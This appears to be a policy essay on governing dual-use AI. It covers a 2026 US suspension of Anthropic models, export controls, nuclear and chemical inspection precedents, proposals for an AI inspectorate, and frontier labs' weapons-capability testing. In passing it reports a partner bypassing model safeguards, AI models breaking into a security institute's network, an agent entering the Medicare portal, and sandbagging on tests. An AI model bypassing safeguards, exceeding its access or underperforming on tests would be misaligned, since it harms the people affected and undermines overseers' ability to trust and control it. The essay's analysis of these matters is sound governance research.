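Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that made a cyberweapon possible. He said the government then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness".

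Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. The eight included GPT-5.5, a competitor's public model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that a letter to Anthropic could not bind. If those tests are right, the order denied attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, while defenders lost a useful tool.

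#### The return of the models

On 26 June Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and the letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing, computing power and quick reports of serious misuse.

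An export control official could call this a success, since a regulator found a weakness and got it fixed within three weeks. But the government could probably have obtained the fix with less disruption. A national authority that doubts a shipment normally holds that shipment rather than closing the factory.

#### Criticism

Much of the criticism concerned procedure. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later a company needed a licence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the letter as the licensing regime the order had ruled out, with even less process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had no formal test or threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous. Because the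 Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a general release early in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that after the Anthropic order no company could treat such a request as voluntary. He accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that officials kept the review scheme secret after finishing it in August. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in *Lawfare* in October, Conner (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the scheme covered, who had access to it or whether companies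 could share their models with other governments.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a licensing law with clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic also wanted a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases. The dispute was therefore mainly about who may use this power, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. People working on responsible AI have spent years on those questions of accountability, while export control offices traditionally work in secret because their files contain trade secrets and intelligence. Secrecy causes little trouble when an official delays a shipment of machine tools, but it is a problem when hundreds of millions of people lose a product and want to know why.

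Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to do this, Americans could have kept access to the models. But checking everyone's passport would intrude on privacy and exclude people without papers, and an ethics board should hear about these drawbacks before the compliance office buys the system.

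### Open models, ageing lists and complaints of denial

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that export controls do little to restrict open-weight models, and that users can remove the models' safeguards by further training. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. One such point is the supply of chips, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. Another is the moment before publication, but to use it a government would have to narrow the exemption for published material.

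That would raise constitutional questions in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Even a rule that survived in court would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. A contributor to Just Security expects that suppressing American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones without slowing China down.

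Lists also go out of date quickly and are slow to update. Nvidia needed only months to design chips that stayed below the 2022 limits, while the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software took eight years to get into American law. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so since 2022 several Western governments have adopted matching national controls instead of waiting for an agreed list. Catch-all clauses stay current much longer because they cover forbidden uses, such as missile programmes, whatever software is involved. But they only work if somebody knows or suspects the use. This supports the joint review in the Ghent example, since an engineer may understand what a request means long before any official hears of it. Letters to single companies are the fastest tool, but the Anthropic case showed that they can be arbitrary. A government could keep the speed and reduce the arbitrariness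 by publishing its reasons within a fixed time and letting a court review them.

Many governments object more fundamentally that export controls let rich countries withhold technology from everyone else. China made this argument in its 2021 UN resolution on peaceful uses and has returned to the subject since. The resolution urges states not to maintain restrictions on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes where those restrictions go against their international obligations. It draws on older bargains such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the resolution, most of them developing countries. Western governments mostly opposed it, arguing that it would undermine existing control regimes.

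The complaint has some force. The supplier groups decide in private, and the countries that their lists affect most are largely excluded from those decisions. In June 2026 even America's allies experienced something similar. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites a technology industry source who said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

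China has export controls of its own, however, and objects mainly to those that others impose on it. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 2020 it adopted a general export control law and began to require licences for exporting certain recommendation algorithms. Defenders of the regimes add that exports requiring a licence can still be approved, and that Security Council resolution 1540 obliges every state to control the means of making weapons of mass destruction.

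Admitting more countries would answer part of the objection. India criticised the regimes for decades as a club of the privileged, then joined three of the four between 2016 and 2018 and now helps write their control lists. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members have never admitted it.

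## Declarations and inspections: the examples of nuclear energy and chemistry

An export licence depends largely on what buyers say about themselves, and the government that grants it may never learn what they did with the goods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) go further. Under both, civilian plants declare what they hold or produce, and international inspectors visit to check the declarations. People who want an international inspectorate for AI usually have one of these systems in mind.

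### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states that forgo nuclear weapons also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, countries with nuclear technology undertake to share it. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian plants that they volunteer, so most of the burden of inspection falls on states without nuclear weapons.

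In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. The IAEA's figures for 2024 were similar, with visits to about 1,300 sites.

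Inspectors want to know whether enough material for a bomb could have disappeared. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, allowing for losses in manufacture. To look for a loss, the plant's staff and the inspectors draw up a balance, much as a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

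In a plant that handles whole objects, such as a reactor with its numbered fuel assemblies, the difference between the nuclear material on record and the material found in an inventory should be zero. It is rarely zero in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, because every measurement of a liquid or powder has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, extracts 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but the staff measure 560 kg. The missing 40 kg would be enough for five bombs. However, the glossary gives the expected error for this kind of plant as a standard deviation of 1%, which is 80 kg on 8,000 kg. A plant that had diverted nothing would therefore show a discrepancy of 40 kg or more, in either direction, in about six years out of ten.

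An inspector who wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm should react only when more than about 130 kg is missing. The inspector would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Drawing up the balance every month lowers this second figure to 22 kg, because the plant handles only 667 kg between counts. But 22 kg is still enough for nearly three bombs, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats its error every month.

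The plant is invented, but its size is realistic. *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002), an article by the campaign group Greenpeace, put the capacity of the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan at up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Rokkasho's balance for 2007 looked good. According to figures published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, the plant began the year with 737 kg, separated 1,880 kg, shipped none and ended with 2,612 kg. About 6 kg went to waste, decay and unexplained differences. But a 1% measurement error on 1,880 kg is 19 kg, so even this result could not by itself rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

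An older Japanese site, Tokai, had larger discrepancies. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that officials admitted in 1994 that 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line. Dawn's *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reports that the reprocessing plant there had extracted 206 kg less than expected since 1977, about 3% of the total. An official blamed most of the shortfall on poor measurements and miscalculation, a plausible explanation that the material balance could not prove.

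The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on the balance alone. Someone who diverts plutonium might exaggerate the amount lost as waste, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace fuel assemblies with dummies. Cameras, seals and samples make each of these harder. The agency says it aims for credible assurance, not certainty. Some critics consider that too little for plants of this kind. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that countries should not run such plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance that no significant diversion has occurred.

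The balance also does not cover a plant that nobody has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the agency believes it can give credible assurances about a whole country only where the protocol is in force. Some governments have still not adopted it. In September 2026, for example, Saudi Arabia was preparing to grant inspectors some additional powers without adopting the protocol, according to Internazionale's *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (2026).

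### Chemical inspections

Diplomats call the CWC's test of purpose the general-purpose criterion. It covers every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

Inspectors can measure quantities of material, even though they can't observe intentions. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and is one chemical step away from mustard gas. A pen manufacturer would not need to explain having a few drums of it, but would need to explain having 500 tonnes if it made few pens.

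A rule that covers every toxic chemical would be impossible to police everywhere, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds three lists, called schedules. They determine only who must file declarations and receive inspectors.

| Group | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very few, mostly research and medicine | No country may hold more than one tonne in total; inspectors visit the few permitted sites |
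| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Limited, such as inks | Declaration above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times that |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale, such as plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Nearly everything | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some; inspection above 200 tonnes |

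The last group is included because a plant that makes pesticides or medicines may have equipment that could also make nerve agents. On a routine visit, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tour the declared plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, they made 241 industrial inspections, around 170 of them at plants in the last group. Roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit about once every twenty years, whereas nuclear sites average more than two verifications a year.

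Any of the 193 members can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. Members have been reluctant to use this power. A mistaken accusation would be embarrassing, and the accused state might retaliate with one of its own.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

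In the 1980s, Western companies sold Iraq and Libya ingredients and equipment for making poison gas. In 1984, a leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical manufacturers didn't want the public to associate their business with poison gas, and supporting a ban on chemical weapons was an obvious way to prevent that.

The chemical industry also helped to write the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before and after the 1989 meeting in Canberra, industry associations advised negotiators on what inspectors needed to see, and companies hosted trial inspections. The treaty protects confidential information. During a challenge inspection, its "managed access" provisions allow a site to cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit which rooms inspectors enter.

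The treaty also made it expensive to stay outside. It required members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented American producers, warned that the United States could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it did not join, and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

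Industry's support was not enough to enforce the treaty. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. Inspectors established that it had done so, and the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), which compares five international security agreements, attributes the lack of further action to Russia's vetoes in the Security Council and the OPCW's limited enforcement powers.

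### Why biological inspections failed

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. The Soviet Union's secret programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Its scale became clear only after one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989 and another to the United States in 1992. Since 1987, members have been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but nobody checks the reports and many governments don't send them.

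In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification methods. A second group then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from the most relevant sites and allowed visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

Wasil and colleagues report two American objections to the protocol. The first was that it would detect too few violations. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The second was that inspections could expose companies' proprietary information. Both objections were reasonable, but they were hard to satisfy together, because inspections thorough enough to detect more violations would also have exposed more proprietary information.

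American drug companies opposed routine visits throughout the negotiations. A company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe that makes a drug efficiently. An inspector could carry the microbe away on a swab and grow more of it, which isn't possible with a sample of an ordinary chemical. Drug companies also had fewer reasons to cooperate than chemical companies, because the public did not associate them with germ warfare and no trade ban threatened their exports if the protocol failed.

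Industry opposition was only one reason the protocol failed. European governments supported the draft even though their countries also had large drug companies. The new Bush administration distrusted multilateral treaties, and American officials wanted to protect their biodefence programme. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the programme included secret projects which some experts thought came close to breaking the BWC. Drug companies' opposition gave the administration another reason to reject the protocol, but the administration might have rejected it anyway.

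### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains such outcomes with two measures that Hickey later borrowed for AI: how alike a technology's civilian and military uses look, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, an agreement needs closer monitoring to detect cheating, but if the technology is also deeply integrated, that monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper examines 24 technologies used for weapons, counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time.

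| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian and military uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with little or restricted inspection: 16 cases, including warships and tanks |
| **Civilian and military uses hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection or a narrow scope: 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology |

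Rockets provide some of the better evidence because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over them at different times with different results. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both as part of a freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

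By contrast, as satellites became more versatile, each side feared that the other could turn a civilian spacecraft into a weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators even wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Relations between the superpowers also improved and worsened over these years, but the satellite talks stalled in 1979 while the same governments were signing a treaty on missiles.

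Nuclear inspections fit the theory well. A bomb programme and a power programme may use the same enrichment plant, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they also saw a benefit in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

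Vaynman and Volpe classify chemistry as a technology with few uses because armies used poison gas for only a few tasks, even though the civilian chemical industry reaches into almost every part of the economy. This exception is encouraging for AI because it means that wide civilian use alone doesn't rule out inspections, and companies can bargain for limits on what inspectors see. However, armies use AI for far more tasks than they ever used poison gas.

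Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, where traditional arms control faces insurmountable problems. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but their 29 cases do not test it directly. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of AI does. They note that including such technologies would seem to strengthen their case, because no agreements limit them, but that states had little to gain from limiting most of them. If governments came to fear advanced AI as they fear nuclear weapons, they would have more to gain from limiting it and might accept inspections that they would now refuse.

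Wasil and colleagues draw a simpler lesson, that effective verification is essential. The BWC does look weak beside the NPT and CWC, but five agreements can't show how much of the difference is due to inspections. Biology lacks inspections partly because it is hard to inspect, and the same difficulty would have helped the Soviet Union hide its programme from inspectors. In Iran, an exiled opposition group, not inspectors, first revealed the secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA followed up. An AI agreement would need the same kind of help from insiders, and therefore legal protection for employees who report a violation.

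### What inspectors could count in AI

The parts of an AI system differ greatly in how easy they are to inspect.

| What inspectors check | Can they count it? | What a violation leaves behind | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | A gap in the inventory | Reactor fuel assemblies |
| Large data centres | Yes, from power use, construction and satellite images | An undeclared building that uses a lot of electricity | Undeclared nuclear plants |
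| Training runs | Partly, from operators' records or monitoring built into chips | Computing time that nobody can explain | Plutonium production |
| Model weights | No, because copies are identical | Often nothing | Strains of microbes |
| Use | Only by reading requests and answers | A suspicious conversation, if someone keeps it | Intentions under the general-purpose criterion |

#### Chips and data centres

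Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can be counted. A data centre that starts the year with 100,000 AI chips, receives 20,000 and sends 5,000 away should have 115,000. If inspectors find 114,000, 1,000 chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The operator may have scrapped some chips without recording it, but in that case it can show inspectors the remains.

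It is harder to say whether 1,000 missing chips matter, because AI has no agreed significant quantity. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 40% of them useful, would contribute roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a day. A thousand such chips could run a stolen model on the first day, but they would need about eight years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the limit in the abandoned American rule on model weights, and less than ten months for a run of 10<sup>25</sup>.

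The limit would also have to fall over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models.

The world also lacks an inventory of AI chips to start from. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That estimate is too uncertain to serve as the opening stock in a balance. A register could cover new chips as they leave the factory, but unregistered ones would take years to wear out.

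Counting chips would not show how they are being used. Operators' records could show how long a training run lasted and how many chips it used, but inspectors would need a way to check whether the records were complete.

#### Model weights

The accounting equation used for nuclear material can't detect the copying of model weights. Stealing plutonium reduces the closing stock, but copying weights leaves the original file in place, so the opening and closing stocks match, no shipment is recorded, and the balance is zero. A digital fingerprint can prove that a file has not changed, but it can't show how many copies exist.

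A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a playing card. Sending it over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes. Open-weight models are released to be copied, so there is no closed stock to protect.

Inspectors could still examine how well a company guards its weights by checking who has access, whether large transfers set off an alarm and whether staff can plug in their own drives. Such an inspection would assess security rather than count copies. It would make theft harder but could not prove that nobody had already taken a copy.

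#### Intended use

Governments could easily write a general-purpose criterion for AI, such as a ban on developing or using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The CWC and BWC largely do this already, because they ban making these weapons by any means. But inspectors can check compliance in chemistry because the criterion refers to types and quantities of chemicals. Five hundred tonnes of an ingredient is suspicious, whereas a long conversation about viruses may come from a vaccine laboratory or a biology student. To distinguish weapons work from legitimate research, inspectors would have to read people's conversations, which few governments or companies would allow foreign officials to do.

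### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like an IAEA eventually. The UN Secretary-General said the following month he favoured the idea. Neither proposed a detailed system, and later writers have meant rather different things by an IAEA for AI.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, describes an inspectorate with access to at least some of the world's supply chains for computing power. Brundage wants it to know where the biggest data centres are, check that chips do not disappear and that nobody smuggles out model weights, and test the systems there against agreed safety and security standards. It would also need expert staff from many countries whom all sides trust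 to establish facts impartially.

He thinks computing power should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for producing them. He contrasts these two companies with the nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers with countries that have finished weapons, but his point about suppliers is sound. A register that starts at TSMC's factories could cover most of the best new chips, at least until China makes comparable ones in quantity.

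*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent certain models from being built. It would combine a worldwide chip register, identity checks on buyers, export and production controls, and limits in the hardware itself. For example, chips might stop working without a renewed licence, or be unusable for training runs above a set size. Experts would regularly lower this threshold as training became more efficient, guided by tests of models' abilities. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready and does not assume that governments are willing.

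*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA already uses, leaving aside whether the world needs a new agency. The feasibility of adapting these tools to AI varies. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reports by developers, for instance on misuse and outside audits, get a medium rating because they depend on companies' goodwill. Inventories of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating.

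That order is awkward for supporters of inspections because the hardware inventory, the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, is rated low even though it would give inspectors the most information. It needs a central body with the power to demand it. The database needs no such body, but it contains only what companies and governments have published or accidentally revealed. The inventory's low rating reflects a lack of institutions rather than a technical obstacle, since data-centre operators already keep inventories for their own purposes.

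### Objections and replies

#### Inspections would expose too much

A visitor to a data centre might learn how a company connects its chips, which customers it serves and what it is training. A government would worry that the visitor might also see military work in the same building. These problems put AI in the dead zone, and they contributed to the failure of the BWC protocol.

Managed access offers a partial answer. Inspectors could count chips and read power meters without opening a file. Krawec suggests that hardware reports should be confidential, as states' declarations to the IAEA are. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that would automatically alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code. But each side would have to trust that the device reported only violations, and defence ministries would try to keep chips that send messages to a foreign authority out of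 their buildings. For now, an agreement to count hardware looks much easier to negotiate than one to check what runs on it.

#### Violations could happen too fast

The IAEA plans its inspections around how long it would take to turn material into parts for a bomb. It estimates that this takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year from having a weapon, so that diplomats would have time to respond to a violation.

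Brundage warns that the equivalent time for AI might be hours, minutes or even seconds, for instance if a company switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. He calls this the last-mile problem, and adds that the ten largest data centres would be fairly easy to monitor but the largest thousand would not. He suggests using AI systems as auditors, which could monitor continuously. That might be possible, but the inspected company would need assurance that the auditor wouldn't leak its information, and everyone else would need assurance that the auditor hadn't been deceived. For a new training run that takes months, ordinary inspections would be fast enough.

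#### Inspectors cannot enforce anything

The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but it can't punish anyone. After the Iranian exiles' revelations in 2002, the agency's reports on Iran led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying with it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although Brundage notes that hardly anyone disputed the agency's main findings.

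Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that the country had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, an AFP report from June 2026. That stockpile amounts to more than ten significant quantities, and the agency doesn't know what has happened to it. In April 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, told Euronews (2026) that any agreement without inspectors would be "an illusion of an agreement". But an agreement with inspectors can also collapse if a major power leaves it, as happened with Iran.

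Enforcement would be even harder for AI. The United States and China lead the field, and both can veto action by the Security Council. An AI inspectorate would also have to begin with the countries that already have the most dangerous capability, whereas under the NPT the nuclear-weapon states are hardly inspected at all.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow on strategic nuclear arms are a better precedent in one respect, because each power inspected the other. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a bilateral AI agreement could borrow from them. Under the first treaty, which took effect in 1994, inspectors continuously monitored some missile factories. But Russia halted inspections under the last treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Mutual inspection lasted while both sides thought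 it served them, and it ended because of a war that had little to do with the treaty's terms.

#### Other countries and companies would have no reason to join

The NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues propose that an AI agreement should likewise share the benefits of safe AI. Access to computing power and advanced models would be valuable to countries that have little of either. But sharing them would also spread the capabilities that the agreement is meant to contain, as nuclear cooperation sometimes did. In its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

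Companies would also need a reason to accept inspections. The CWC's ban on trade with non-member states gave chemical manufacturers one, and control of the chip supply could do the same for AI companies. If only data centres that accepted inspections could buy the best chips, companies would lose more by refusing inspections than by accepting them. This would work only while the chip-making countries agreed among themselves, and a rival supplier of good chips would weaken it. AI companies would probably also want to help write the rules and hold trial inspections before anything became binding, as chemical companies did.

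#### Rules on behaviour as an alternative

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate what people do with a technology in the dead zone instead of who has it. Governments could agree, for example, not to let AI agents attack hospitals or nuclear command systems. Such a rule doesn't require counting chips or weights. But states can respond only after someone has broken it, and in cyberspace they would first have to work out who did. For a pathogen that spreads between people, that response would come too late.

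## Testing AI models for weapons-related abilities

Nobody can count the copies of an AI model, but its developer can test its abilities before releasing it. Companies that build the most capable models now routinely test whether a model could help make a CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapon or break into protected computers, and restrict the model if it could. This is non-proliferation work, done mostly by employees of civilian companies under safety frameworks that the companies wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. By November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues had listed twelve, all of which made preventing misuse a priority.

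### From a threat to a release

The frameworks use different terms but follow much the same steps. A company names a threat, sets a threshold, tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it. In August and September 2026, OpenAI followed these steps with GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses mainly on threats that meet five criteria. AI must have a plausible way of causing the harm, and testers must be able to measure progress towards it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided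 that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself met all five.

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each threat, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack considerably easier, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model at the Critical level makes a new kind of attack possible. In cybersecurity, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for those at the Critical level.

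Companies mostly test models with benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a set of questions, written by specialists, with known answers that a computer can mark. It is easy to repeat, but it reveals little about the depth of a model's knowledge, and the score is meaningless if the questions were in the training data. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to get dangerous help from the model. This is more realistic, but the results depend on the testers, and OpenAI found that its experts varied a good deal in creativity and motivation. Red teams can also look for the wrong thing. Boulanin and colleagues recount that OpenAI prepared for people to use GPT-2 and GPT-3 for malware and political deception, but users wanted spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

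Neither method can show that nobody will get more out of a model than the testers did. A model may also perform worse in a test than in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Results therefore often take the form of a double negative. For Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level.

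OpenAI moved its tests of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks, strengthened protection of its weights and monitored its reasoning for risky actions. The company also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra on 3 September as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to give a group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities first. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

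The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development. This may have complied with the rule, because OpenAI had not yet concluded on 7 August that Astra was Critical, but an outsider could hardly check. In 27 days OpenAI judged whether its own rule applied, designed the remedy and approved the result. Still, the framework seems to have changed what the company did, which no one can show for most codes of conduct.

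Deciding whether to release a model also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a company, such as the one in which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. OpenAI's framework requires some safeguards for large-scale internal use of models at the High cyber level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release, though it has separate rules for models that might escape human control.

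### Thresholds at three companies

The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind look broadly similar, but the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers a different set of weapons from the other two frameworks. Each of the three also measures a model's help against a different baseline.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Give novices "meaningful" help to create known threats | Give actors with low to medium resources "uplift" that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
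| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological one without human help | No separate level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under study, in consultation with the US government | Same level as chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical levels | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
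| Starting point for comparison | The best AI models of 2023, for new weapons only | The tools of 2021, for chemical and biological weapons | A world without generative AI |

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower CBRN level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. This was useful because a poisoning that killed thirty people would fall far below the other companies' definitions of catastrophe.

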